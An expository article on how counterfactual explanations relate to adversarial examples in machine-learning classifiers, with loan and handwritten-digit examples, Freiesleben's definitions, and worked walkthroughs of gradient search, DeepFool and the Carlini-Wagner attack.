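# Counterfactual explanations, adversarial examples and concept-based diagnosis of classifier errors

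## Classifiers, decision boundaries and changed inputs

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might assign a loan application to "grant" or "refuse", or a picture of a handwritten digit to one of the ten digits. Modern classifiers learn to do this from examples, and the larger ones contain millions of internal numbers, so nobody can find the reason for a decision by inspecting the model. One alternative is to change the input and see whether the decision changes. If a slightly different application would have got the loan, the difference between the two applications is at least part of the reason the first one failed. A counterfactual is an altered input that is as close as possible to the original but receives a different decision. A counterfactual explanation gives the difference between the two inputs as the reason for the original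 decision. The search for counterfactuals often also produces adversarial examples, which are inputs close to the original that receive a different, incorrect decision.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, describes two cases where people want such changed inputs for quite different reasons. In the first, a woman applies for a loan through a bank's web portal. She enters her age, salary, capital, number of open loans and number of pets, and an automated system refuses her. She could ask what minimal change to the form would have turned the refusal into an approval. A useful answer for her would be €5,000 more salary a year and one fewer open loan, because she can work towards that or dispute it. An engineer at the bank could ask the same question to check whether the model weighs sensible factors, and a cheat could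 ask it to find out what to lie about. In Freiesleben's story, adding two pets to the form is enough, and the bank probably never asks applicants to prove how many pets they have.

The second case is a postal service that uses a classifier to read handwritten digits from grey-scale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Whenever a parcel goes to the wrong address, the service pays the sender €5. Its engineers look for the smallest change that turns a five into a six or the reverse, find that the stroke at the lower left makes the difference, and feel reassured, since that is what a person would look at too. An attacker runs a similar search, finds that a few stray dots around a zero make the classifier read a five, and starts putting dotted zeros on parcels. (The pictures behind this story come from two separate papers, so they don't show one classifier passing the first test and failing the second.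 But a single classifier could well do both.)

### The basic terms

In the usual notation, f is the classifier, x is an input and f(x) is the decision. The input is always a list of numbers, five for the loan form and 784 for the digit, one per pixel. The classifier first computes a score (also called a logit) for each class. The digit classifier computes ten scores and picks the class with the highest one.

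The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision changes from one class to another. If only salary and open loans counted, the bank's boundary could be drawn on paper as a line between approvals and refusals, and the refused applicant would want the shortest way across. The boundary between fives and sixes lies in a space of 784 dimensions and cannot be drawn, but the gradient can help find a way across it. The gradient of a score lists how steeply that score rises or falls as each input number changes a little. For the digit, it consists of 784 slopes, which show which pixels to darken and which to lighten to raise the score for "six" as fast as possible. Anyone with full access to a neural network can compute the gradient with little computation. An outsider has to send in trial inputs and observe the outputs.

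"Smallest change" also presupposes a distance, a rule that turns the difference between two inputs into one number. The form doesn't specify whether €5,000 of salary is a bigger change than one open loan, and the choice of distance can change the answer completely. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. (The network returns a number instead of a class, so it is not strictly a classifier, but the search works the same way.) They then searched for the smallest change that would make the prediction exactly average. One white student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. When a point of grade average counted the same as a point of exam score, the nearest solution was a grade average of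 −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a drastic change in grade average counted as small. After the researchers rescaled both by how much they vary between students, the nearest solution for the same student and network was a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

The data manifold is the small part of the input space that realistic inputs fill. A search that only minimises distance can easily leave the manifold and produce an impossible input, such as a student with a grade average of −1.6. For handwritten digits, almost every possible grid of 784 grey values lies off the manifold and looks like television static. The classifier still assigns a class to these grids, although it had no training examples like them.

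The true label of an input is the class it really belongs to, usually as competent people judge it. Most handwritten digits have a true label, but static doesn't, and neither does a scrawl on which experts disagree. Loan decisions are harder to label. Browne and Swift (2020) point out in *Semantics and explanation* that anyone can check the claim "this digit is a 6" independently of the classifier, whereas a bank's automated refusal itself determines whether the applicant gets the loan, so there is no separate fact for it to match. Eventual repayment could serve as the true label, but an applicant who never received the money has no chance to repay it. Without a true label, nobody can show that the classifier got either kind of changed input wrong.

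A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a class that holds in the training data but not in general. Suppose that the bank's past customers with several pets happened to repay more often. A model trained on their records could then score applicants with pets higher, and the two invented pets would change its decision. The law-school network is a similar real case. Models trained on those records tend to pick up a bias against black students, and this one did. For the black students whose results Wachter and colleagues list, the nearest counterfactual always changed the student's race to white, once they restricted race to the two values in the data. This is good evidence that the prediction depended on race, but it doesn't show whether the link in the records was spurious, because that depends on the records and the world they describe. Wachter and colleagues also warn that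 a feature can affect the model's predictions even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, although the model clearly used race.

A neural network transforms its input layer by layer before producing scores. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents the input at one of these inner layers. Two fives in different handwriting may have similar embeddings even if they share few dark pixels.

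### Where the two kinds of changed input come from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network assign it to a different class of their choosing. For every image they tried, they found an altered version very close to the original that did so. In one set of photographs, the changes were barely visible to a person, but a well-known image network of the time classified every altered photograph as an ostrich. One would expect a network that recognises objects well to tolerate such small changes, since they don't alter what the picture shows.

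Their experiment with handwritten digits shows that the direction of the change matters far more than its size. When a search altered digits to make a particular network misclassify them, that network's accuracy fell to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as strong left accuracy at 51%, even though people could hardly read the digits. The weakness also carried over to networks trained on different images. The group trained networks on separate halves of the training set, then tested a network from the second half on images altered against a network of the same design from the first. Its error rate was 5.9%, against 2.4% under random noise of about the same strength. This effect was small, but when they enlarged the alterations by roughly half, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% under equally strong noise.

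Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation based on a simple classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If someone shifts every pixel slightly in the direction its weight favours, each shift barely changes the score, but the effects of hundreds of shifts add up. Random noise of the same size pushes the score in both directions and mostly cancels out, which would explain why it does so little damage. On this account, neural networks behave enough like the simple classifier to share the weakness. The gradient gives the favoured direction for every pixel at once, so one step is enough. The group tested this on a simple classifier that told threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%. When they made each pixel lighter or darker by a quarter of the range from blank to full ink, the error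 rate rose to 99%, although people can still read the digits easily. Researchers still dispute whether this explains adversarial examples in general, and Freiesleben lists three rival accounts.

Counterfactual explanations came out of a disagreement among lawyers over whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was about to take effect, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues thought it gave no binding right. They also doubted that describing a model's internals would help anybody, since even their small law-school network has 941 weights. They proposed telling people which facts outside the model the decision depended on. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000 a year, and that she would have got it if she earned £45,000. They took the idea from the philosophy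 of counterfactual statements, where "if she had earned more, she would have got the loan" is a claim about the closest possible world in which she does earn more.

Wachter and colleagues intend such a statement to help a person understand why the decision was made, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a better result next time. A single statement may not do all three. If the closest change is to something she can't alter, such as her age, it may help her contest the decision but is useless as advice. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several different counterfactuals instead of only the nearest one. Advice can also become outdated. Freiesleben notes that by the time the applicant has raised her salary and paid off a loan, she may be five years older and the bank may refuse her for that, or it may have replaced the model.

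The law has since moved towards the proposal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union found "a genuine right to an explanation" in the GDPR. The case began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies that right. The judges held that, for credit profiles of this kind, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. That permits an explanation very like the £45,000 sentence but doesn't require one.

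Wachter and colleagues knew the earlier work on images and described an adversarial change as "a counterfactual by a different name", a claim that later writers dispute.

### Why a changed pattern of pixels explains little

The £45,000 sentence is informative because the applicant already knows what income is, but nobody has a comparable understanding of pixel 412. Goodfellow and colleagues displayed the pattern of lighter and darker pixels that made the classifier for threes and sevens fail, and remarked that a person would not readily recognise it as related to those digits. For that very simple classifier, the pattern was the most damaging change possible within the size limit on each pixel. So a person can have an exactly correct answer to "what is the smallest change that alters the decision?" and learn almost nothing from it.

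Browne and Swift generalize this point. The computation is the same whether the numbers represent incomes or grey values, and they think an answer's usefulness depends on whether those numbers mean something to the person who receives it. Making the change shorter does not help by itself. They cite experiments in which altering a single pixel made a network misclassify most images, but "this pixel should have been redder" means little to a person, even though it is brief. The features a person would mention, such as a loop or a wheel, are spread over many pixels, which differ from picture to picture.

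Even so, each pattern may well contain something meaningful, obscured by whatever is peculiar to the network it was computed against. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the changes computed against several different networks makes shapes that people can identify begin to emerge, in one case a frog. Someone with a single classifier and a single puzzling error would not see these shapes, and the researchers do not rule out that other factors contribute to the misclassification.

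Some changed images are easy to interpret, like the five and the six that differ by a stroke at the lower left, because the change has a name. A concept is a property that people can name and recognise in an input, such as a stroke, stripes, snow or blur. Browne and Swift imagine an explanation that uses a concept for a photograph labelled "building". The explanation would be that an inner unit that generally responds to hubcaps had a value of 0.32, and that the label would have been "car" if the value had been 0.87. Such units are hard to find. Some units respond to one recognisable thing, but others respond to a mixture, and Browne and Swift mention one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

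Szegedy and colleagues had already found a reason to look beyond single units. They collected the digits that produced the highest values in one unit of an inner layer, and these digits shared a feature, such as a round stroke at the bottom. When they repeated this with random mixtures of units, which amount to random directions in the embedding, the shared features were just as easy to see. If the meaningful properties belong to the embedding as a whole and not to its separate units, then a concept such as "stroke at the lower left" might correspond to a direction that one could learn from examples.

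## When a counterfactual explanation is an adversarial example

Wachter and colleagues made their remark about "a counterfactual by a different name" while discussing DeepFool, an attack algorithm that looks for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier put it in another class. The refused loan applicant's question has the same form. In all three accounts in this section, one formula covers both searches. The accounts differ on whether the results are the same kind of thing and, if not, what distinguishes them. An engineer who gets a changed digit back from such a search needs an answer so she can judge whether the classifier has drawn a sensible line between fives and sixes or made a mistake.

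### Close worlds and possible worlds

Wachter and colleagues took the idea of the closest possible world from the philosopher David Lewis, whose account depends on what makes one world close to another. As Freiesleben summarises it, a close world keeps the laws of nature, avoids widespread and varied violations of them, and matches the actual course of events for as long as possible. Differences in single facts matter little. Lewis conceded that this similarity was the main weakness of his theory. Wachter and colleagues replace it with a distance between two lists of numbers, which requires no knowledge of what causes what.

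Their version also concerns what someone believes, not what is true. They start from the pattern "if q were false, S would not believe p", where S can be a person or, by extension, a classifier. Their example is a person who trusts someone for being a Capricorn. It may be true that she wouldn't trust him if he had another star sign, and this explains her trust, even though star signs have no bearing on honesty. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation can be correct about a classifier that is badly wrong about the world. The definition doesn't require the decision on the changed input to be right.

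Wachter and colleagues still see two differences between their counterfactuals and the usual attacks on images. The attacks mostly change many variables slightly, whereas a person can only use an explanation that changes a few. They also suggest, informally, that the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the "space of real-images", and so don't come from a possible world. They conclude that a counterfactual has to be possible as well as close, and that counterfactuals won't be reliable explanations for images until researchers can describe which images are possible.

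### Whether the changed features mean anything

Browne and Swift reject both differences. Against the first, they cite single-pixel attacks, which change as few variables as possible and still explain nothing. This doesn't flatly contradict Wachter and colleagues, who wrote only that most attacks spread their changes and who cite the one-pixel work in a footnote. But it shows that preferring few changes, as they recommend, isn't enough to turn an attack into an explanation. A distance that matched human judgement perfectly wouldn't help either, because it would count the barely altered photographs of Szegedy and colleagues as extremely close to the originals, and a search using it could still return them.

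Browne and Swift dispute the second difference by citing researchers whose attacks still worked after they printed the altered images and photographed them with poor cameras. They grant that such a pattern would hardly arise by chance, but they find it odd to call these images impossible when people manipulate images all the time and an attacker can place one in the street. Wachter and colleagues could answer that they meant images a classifier receives when nobody interferes. That would be a fair reading, but it wouldn't help the postal service, which also has to handle parcels that dishonest customers have drawn on.

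According to Browne and Swift, counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples in their semantics, meaning the relation between a sign and what it stands for. By that test, an income figure can explain a decision, but the redness of one pixel can't. A counterfactual showing that a hiring decision depended on race or age still explains the decision, even though it also gives a reason to disregard it. On this view, explanations of image classifiers need features with meanings. Concept vectors, which are directions in the embedding that are learned from examples, are one attempt to supply them.

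Freiesleben objects that if meaning made the difference, attacks and explanations would coincide wherever the features are meaningful, but they don't. Researchers have built attacks on tabular data by asking experts which features are irrelevant to the decision and changing those. Others, without looking for concepts inside the network, have produced image counterfactuals that people seem to understand. The loan form is another example, because everybody understands "two more pets" and it is still a way to cheat.

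Browne and Swift could rightly reply that "two more pets" does explain the refusal, because it exposes a bad reason for it. But their account would then specify when a changed input explains a decision, not whether the new decision is an error.

### Freiesleben's definitions

Freiesleben wants a distinction that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, since a cheat may want a counterfactual and an attacker may want a realistic image. He fixes a classifier f, an input x and a distance d, and defines five terms:

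- An alternative to x is any input x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- An ε-alternative is an alternative with d(x′, x) < ε, where ε is some chosen positive number.
- A counterfactual to x is an alternative for which d(x′, x) is as small as possible.
- An input is misclassified if the classifier's decision differs from its true label.
- An adversarial to x is an ε-alternative that is misclassified.

The main difference is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, and so must have a true label, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. For Freiesleben, a counterfactual explanation presents a counterfactual in a way that a person can understand. He therefore keeps Browne and Swift's concern, but as a condition on how someone presents the changed input, not on the input itself.

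The second, less important difference is that a counterfactual explanation should be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example need not be. Suppose a slightly higher salary is enough to get a woman the loan, but a search returns a more distant alternative in which she has the higher salary and is also a man. The change of gender had no effect, but she would reasonably think it was part of the cause. Only the closest alternative rules out this mistake. An attacker may even prefer a larger change than necessary, because adversarial examples well past the decision boundary transfer better to other classifiers.

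A counterfactual exists whenever the classifier makes at least two different decisions and there is a closest input that gets a different decision from the original. The second condition always holds for digital images, which have finitely many possible pixel values. An adversarial example may not exist if ε is too small, and if ε is very large, even an input that looks nothing like the original can qualify. Freiesleben lets ε depend on how close the attacker needs the input to be, which is hard to reconcile with his wish to keep purposes out of the definition. The distinction between counterfactuals and adversarial examples therefore has to depend mainly on misclassification.

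Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples overlap, but neither group contains the other. An altered five that the classifier misreads as a six is an adversarial example but not a counterfactual if it lies slightly farther from the original than the nearest input that changes the prediction. A counterfactual is also an adversarial example when it has a true label, the classifier gets that label wrong, and it lies within ε of the original.

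### The perfect classifier

To show that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples can't be the same objects, Freiesleben imagines an image classifier that gives the true label to every input that has one. If someone starts from a picture of a three and searches for the nearest picture that the classifier labels differently, the search might return a nine that looks much like the three. The nine is a counterfactual, but it can't be an adversarial example, because the classifier never mislabels an input that has a true label.

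Nobody has such a classifier, but an imaginary one is enough to show that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are not identical by definition. If they were, they would coincide for every possible classifier. Later proofs that the two are equivalent hold only under certain conditions, so they don't contradict this.

The argument also needs the search to find a counterfactual, which it will as long as the classifier assigns more than one label. But the result may not be a clear nine. Some images between a clear three and a clear nine are so ambiguous that people can't agree on them, and a classifier can count as perfect however it labels these. The nearest image that changes the classifier's label may well be one of them. It would be a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because it has no true label for the classifier to get wrong. The conclusion still holds, but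 an engineer who hoped to learn how the classifier tells threes from nines would get an ambiguous image instead of a clear nine.

The easiest premise to dispute is that an adversarial example must be misclassified. Anyone who defines an adversarial example as whatever the search returns can deny it. Freiesleben answers that an attacker has no use for an input that the classifier gets right, so nobody would call one adversarial. Browne and Swift unintentionally support him by introducing adversarial examples as altered inputs that make a network misclassify, although their formula requires only that the decision change.

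Freiesleben offers a reason people overlooked the missing condition. Training images of different classes lie far apart, so the nearest input with a different decision is likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such inputs. Searches on images therefore end in misclassification largely by accident. On a short loan form, the features depend on each other in simpler ways and models tend to extrapolate better, so the nearest input with a different decision is less likely to be misclassified.

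### Right and wrong decisions, kept and changed labels

Adding a few stray dots to an image of a five leaves its true label unchanged, but adding a stroke can turn it into a six. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) calls a counterfactual "true" if the search changed the feature that determines the class, and "false" if it changed a confounding feature, which only tends to occur with the class. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do sums but was watching its questioner.) In the paper's example of a true counterfactual, removing the granulosa cells from a picture of an ovarian follicle changes its stage from growing to primordial, which matches how human experts distinguish the two stages. A "teacher", who can be a person, judges each pair of original and changed images.

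Here, a counterfactual is true if its true label changed along with the decision, and false if only the decision changed. Classifying counterfactuals by whether the determining feature changed gives the same result wherever that feature fixes the label. A true counterfactual can still receive a wrong decision, because "true" describes the change to the input.

Suppose that the postal service's classifier only has to tell fives from sixes, and that a search has just flipped one of its decisions. The result then depends on whether the original decision was right and whether the true label changed:

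| | True label kept (false counterfactual) | True label changed (true counterfactual) |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision right | The new decision is wrong. This is an adversarial example if the change is small enough. | The new decision is right. A five has become a six, and the classifier reads a six. |
| Original decision wrong | The new decision is right. This is a correction. | The new decision is wrong. A five that the classifier read as a six has become a six that it reads as a five. |

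The top left entry holds for any number of classes. The original decision matched the true label, which hasn't changed, so any different decision must be wrong. Most of the famous image attacks belong here, because they start from images that the classifier gets right and change them too little for a person to see anything else in the picture. For these images, the decision becomes wrong exactly when it flips, which is why a formula that required only a flip seemed good enough.

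A false counterfactual that starts from a wrong decision need not be an adversarial example. Suppose the classifier reads a blurred five as a six, but reads it as a five once the blur is removed. The sharpened image isn't adversarial, because the classifier now labels it correctly, and the blur becomes a possible cause of the original error. Error diagnosis uses this case. With ten digits instead of two, a flip can also lead from one wrong class to another, such as from six to eight, so the search has to target the true label, which somebody has to know beforehand.

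The bottom right entry is odd because Freiesleben's definition ignores the true label of the original, and so counts this input as an adversarial example too, provided the change is small. Small changes will rarely produce such an input, because they would have to alter which digit the image really shows.

A correction can also be meaningless. Szegedy and colleagues could make a classifier assign images to a class of their choosing with changes that people barely notice, and there is no obvious reason why that class couldn't be the right one. Such a change would correct the error, but the engineer would learn nothing about blur from it. For each entry, the table shows whether the new decision is an error, but not whether the change means anything to a person, which is the question Browne and Swift raise.

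### Inputs whose true label is in doubt

Freiesleben presents the two invented pets as an adversarial example, because the applicant gets the loan although none of her properties have changed. Suppose the true label is whether she would repay, which inventing pets doesn't change. The altered form is adversarial only if she would have defaulted, because only then is the approval an error. If she would have repaid, the refusal was the error and her lie corrected it. She deceived the bank in both cases, but the definition depends only on whether the classifier errs.

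Another applicant, who does keep that many pets, could send in the same form. The classifier would make the same decision for both, but one might repay and the other might not. Because the true label depends on the applicant, nobody can tell from the form alone whether it is adversarial. This problem is rare with photographs, since people can usually judge the label by looking at them. Defining false counterfactuals by the confounding feature makes them simpler to classify. If pets have no effect on repayment, the change is a false counterfactual whoever sends the form. But someone has to establish first that pets have no effect, which can't be done from the bank's records alone.

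Under Freiesleben's definition, a classifier can't misclassify an image that has no label people agree on, so such an image can't be adversarial. Browne and Swift use "adversarial" more broadly and include research on unrecognisable images that networks classify with high confidence. A classifier that is nearly certain that static is a five surely has a fault, and an engineer who checked only labelled inputs would miss it. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) lets the teacher answer "out of distribution" as well as "true" or "false". That answer fits static, but it doesn't obviously fit a scrawl halfway between a five and a six, which could easily turn up on a real parcel.

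Loan and bail decisions are harder still. Browne and Swift hold that these decisions have no independent correct answer. If they are right, a lending model can't misclassify anyone, so nothing in lending counts as an adversarial example in Freiesleben's sense, including his own example of the pets.

One option is to use a later outcome as the label, such as whether a borrower repays a loan or a defendant released on bail returns to court. But the person who asks for an explanation is the refused applicant, and she never gets the chance to repay, so nobody can say which row of the table applies to her. Another option is to use the decision a competent loan officer would make under the bank's written policy, given the verified facts. Every applicant then has a label, but it measures agreement with the policy, which may be bad. An applicant who contests her refusal as an error has to say which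 of these standards it violates.

### Drawing the line by size

Researchers have not agreed on misclassification as the dividing line between counterfactuals and adversarial examples. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) explicitly departs from Freiesleben on this. It returns to the description of an adversarial attack as an imperceptible change and turns that into a limit on how far any single feature may move. Its method uses counterfactuals while training a classifier and also saves unfinished versions of them. The most strongly altered version still within the limit serves as the adversarial example.

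Judging by the size of a change is practical because a program can measure that size, whereas it can't look up the true label of an input it has just generated. The drawback is that an unfinished counterfactual may not have changed the decision yet, so in Freiesleben's terms it may not be an alternative, let alone an adversarial.

The two criteria also separate some familiar cases differently. Freiesleben lists among the well-known adversarial examples a sticker that makes image recognition software detect a toaster. The sticker is visible, so a test of imperceptibility would exclude it. The same test would exclude the threes and sevens that Goodfellow and colleagues altered by a quarter of the range from blank to full ink. Conversely, an invisible change that corrects a wrong decision passes the test, even though the classifier now classifies the image correctly.

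The meaning of "imperceptible" is also unclear for data other than images. Altmeyer and colleagues test their method on nine datasets, only one of which contains images (handwritten digits). Four are artificial sets of points, and four are tables on subjects such as credit and housing. People don't perceive an applicant's debt the way they perceive a digit, so judging whether a change of €200 is small enough to ignore requires knowledge of lending.

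## How the search for a flipped prediction works

A program that looks for a changed input has to balance two quantities: how far the score still is from the one that would flip the decision, and how far the input has moved from the original. Wachter and colleagues add the two together and look for the input x′ that makes the sum as small as possible:

λ · (f(x′) − s)² + d(x, x′)

The term f(x′) is the score, not the decision, because the score changes gradually and the search can use those changes as a guide. The target score is s, which would be 0 for a bank that approves applicants with positive scores and refuses those with negative ones. The weight λ sets the importance of bringing f(x′) close to s relative to keeping x′ close to x. When λ is small, the best x′ barely differs from x, and as λ grows, its score approaches s.

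Papers differ on which term the weight multiplies. Wachter and colleagues put it on the gap, while Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, put it on the distance. Among papers on attacks, Szegedy and colleagues weighted the distance, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, weighted the other term. The two forms have the same solutions, since a weight of 10 on the gap has the same effect as a weight of 0.1 on the distance. But to bring the score closer to the target, one has to raise a weight on the gap or lower a weight on the distance. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that λ increases until the score reaches the target, which fits the formula of Wachter and colleagues but not their own, where a larger λ pulls the changed input back towards the original.

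### Gradient search

For a neural network, the search of Wachter and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Start from a random input, with a modest weight on the gap.
2. Compute the sum and its gradient.
3. Move the input a little way in the direction that lowers the sum, and repeat until the sum stops falling.
4. If the score is still too far from the target, raise the weight and carry on.
5. Run the whole search again from other random inputs and keep the best result.

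This is almost how a network is trained, except that the search adjusts the input instead of the weights. Wachter and colleagues therefore expect any optimiser that can train the network to work here too, and they used a standard one called Adam. The restarts guard against getting stuck in a local minimum, where every small step makes the sum worse although a better solution lies elsewhere. The runner-up solutions can also be useful, because Wachter and colleagues want to offer people several different counterfactuals.

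### One refusal, four explanations

Suppose a bank scores applicants by f = 3a + 4b − 12, where a is salary and b is savings, each in some convenient unit. An applicant with a = 1 and b = 1 scores −5, and the bank refuses her. The decision boundary is the line where 3a + 4b = 12, and the nearest point on it depends on how the bank measures distance:

| Distance | Nearest point (a, b) | What the applicant would hear |
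|---|---|---|
| Euclidean: the straight line | (1.6, 1.8) | Somewhat more salary and savings |
| Manhattan: the sum of the changes | (1, 2.25) | More than twice the savings |
| Maximum: the largest single change | (1.71, 1.71) | The same rise in both |
| Manhattan, with a change in salary counting half | (2.67, 1) | A much higher salary |

Every row is a correct statement about the same classifier. The Manhattan distance produces the sparsest advice because it puts the whole change where a unit of distance buys the most score. That is savings, which add 4 points per unit against 3 for salary. In the last row salary varies twice as much between customers as savings do, so a unit of rescaled distance buys 6 points of salary score, and the advice switches. (Simply counting the changed features would leave the second and fourth rows tied.)

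Wachter and colleagues suggest the Manhattan distance as a sensible first choice, with each change divided by that feature's median absolute deviation. This is the median gap between customers' values and the middle value, so a few extreme customers hardly affect it. They expect the distance to need refining for each subject area. Carlini and Wagner built attacks for three different distances and do not judge which is best for images. For the refused applicant, the choice of distance matters more than any detail of the search, because it determines whether the bank tells her to save or to look for a better-paid job.

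### What the weight does

For a linear score like this one, the best change has an exact formula. Write δ for the change to the input, w for the list of slopes (3, 4), |w|² for the sum of their squares (25) and m for the gap s − f(x), which is 5. With the weight on the distance, and the squared Euclidean distance as d, the search minimises

(w·δ − m)² + λ|δ|²

where w·δ is the resulting change in score. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so (w·δ − m)w + λδ = 0. This can only hold if δ points along w, so δ = t·w for some number t. Substituting gives t|w|² − m + λt = 0, and therefore

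δ = m·w / (λ + |w|²)

The score then rises by m|w|² / (λ + |w|²), which is less than m for every positive λ. The search always stops a little short, and it reaches the target only in the limit as λ goes to 0:

| λ on the distance | Same weight on the gap | Changed input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | (1.12, 1.16) | −4.00 |
| 25 | 0.04 | (1.30, 1.40) | −2.50 |
| 1 | 1 | (1.58, 1.77) | −0.19 |
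| 0.1 | 10 | (1.598, 1.797) | −0.02 |

None of these four inputs would get the loan. In practice a program has to aim slightly past the boundary.

The published paper by Pawelczyk and colleagues has this formula and this limit, but their earlier preprint (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) doesn't. The preprint drops a factor of 1/λ in one step of the algebra and arrives at an "optimal" λ of |w|² / (|w|² − 1), which was supposed to hit the target exactly. For the loan example, that gives 25/24, or about 1.04. In the correct formula, this weight closes 96% of the gap and leaves the applicant with a score of −0.2, still refused. When |w|² is 2, the preprint's λ closes only half the gap. When |w|² is below 1, it is negative, as Pawelczyk and colleagues note. A negative weight rewards distance, so the sum has no minimum. The main conclusion still holds after the correction, but anyone who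 programs the search from the preprint will get the wrong weight.

### DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack

DeepFool does without a weight. It treats the score as if it were linear around the current input and jumps straight to the place where that linear score would be zero:

δ = −f(x)·∇f(x) / |∇f(x)|²

where ∇f(x) is the gradient. If the decision hasn't flipped, it computes a new gradient and jumps again, and the final change is the sum of the jumps. On the loan example, the first jump lands on (1.6, 1.8), exactly the Euclidean answer. On a curved score it can overshoot. Take a classifier with one input and the score a² − 4, starting from a = 1. The decision flips at a = 2, but the first jump goes to 2.5, and since the decision has flipped by then, DeepFool stops there. It has moved the input half as far again as necessary.

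Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to test a defence called defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack aims at a chosen class and minimises

|x′ − x|² + c · ℓ(x′)

where ℓ measures how far the chosen class is from winning. If the target is "six", ℓ is the amount by which the highest other score exceeds the score for "six", and it is zero once "six" leads. An attacker can also demand a lead of a certain size, which makes the result less likely to flip back after a further small disturbance.

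*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a software library, gives pseudo-code for the remaining steps. The program first rewrites each pixel as a function of an unrestricted number, so that no update can push a pixel outside its valid range. It then minimises the sum for one value of c, records the result if it is the closest successful one so far, adjusts c and tries again. This repeated search makes the attack strong but often much slower than others, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016).

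The slope of a squared gap shrinks to zero as the gap closes, which is why the search in the table never quite reaches its target. The loss ℓ instead keeps the same slope right up to the boundary and is zero beyond it, so a finite weight is enough to reach the boundary. If the score for refusing a loan is −f, any c of 0.2 or more moves the applicant exactly to (1.6, 1.8).

A version of the attack that changes as few pixels as possible can't use the gradient of its distance, because a count of changed pixels doesn't vary smoothly. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes Carlini and Wagner's solution, which is to run the Euclidean attack repeatedly, each time on a restricted set of pixels, until it fails, and then return the last successful result. The same method would work for a bank that wanted the shortest possible list of changes.

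All three versions of the attack succeeded on every image against defensive distillation. For explanations too, finding a changed input proves that the decision can flip within that distance, but failing to find one proves very little, because a better search may succeed, as it did here.

### Why a photograph flips invisibly

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on tiny shifts that add up, and for a photograph this is easy to put into numbers. A common size in image classification is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 inputs. Suppose that the score is linear, that every slope is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that the values run from 0 to 1. A change of 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, then shifts the score by only about 0.00004. But if someone moves all 150,528 values by that step, each in the direction that raises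 the score, the total is

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

That would exceed the refused applicant's gap of 5. If the directions were random, the total would typically be about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, the same slopes and step give a total of at most 0.03, which is one reason attacks on digits tend to be visible.

The same arithmetic applies to a search for the closest counterfactual. To raise a score by exactly 5 at the smallest Euclidean distance, the formula moves every value by 0.85 of one grey level, which nobody could see. A search that works correctly, run by someone with no hostile purpose, can therefore return an invisible change, because with these slopes that is the nearest one. Asking for the fewest changed values wouldn't help much either. A single value can move by 1 at most, which adds 0.01 to the score, so at least 500 values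 would have to go from one extreme to the other, leaving visible specks all over the photograph.

Real networks are nonlinear and their slopes vary, but Carlini and Wagner found a very similar extreme case. They made Inception v3, an image classifier, misclassify photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which moves a value by one grey level.

### Searching among realistic inputs

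One response is to search only among realistic inputs. This requires a generative model, such as a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns such a list back into a full input. The space of these lists is called the latent space. After training on real records, the decoder mostly produces records that resemble them.

C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method that Pawelczyk and colleagues introduced in 2020, encodes the refused application and picks random points within a small radius of the encoding. It then decodes those points and checks whether the classifier approves any of them. If not, it widens the radius. The method needs no gradient, so it also works on classifiers without one. It can also hold features such as age fixed while it changes the rest.

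A 2018 attack called natural adversarial examples works in nearly the same way as C-CHVAE. It originally used a different kind of generative model and a separately trained network that maps inputs into the latent space. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the two methods minimise the same objective if they use the same generative model and C-CHVAE holds no features fixed. The proof is short because the two formulas differ only in notation. With the same generative model, the only remaining difference is that C-CHVAE can hold fixed the features that the applicant can't change.

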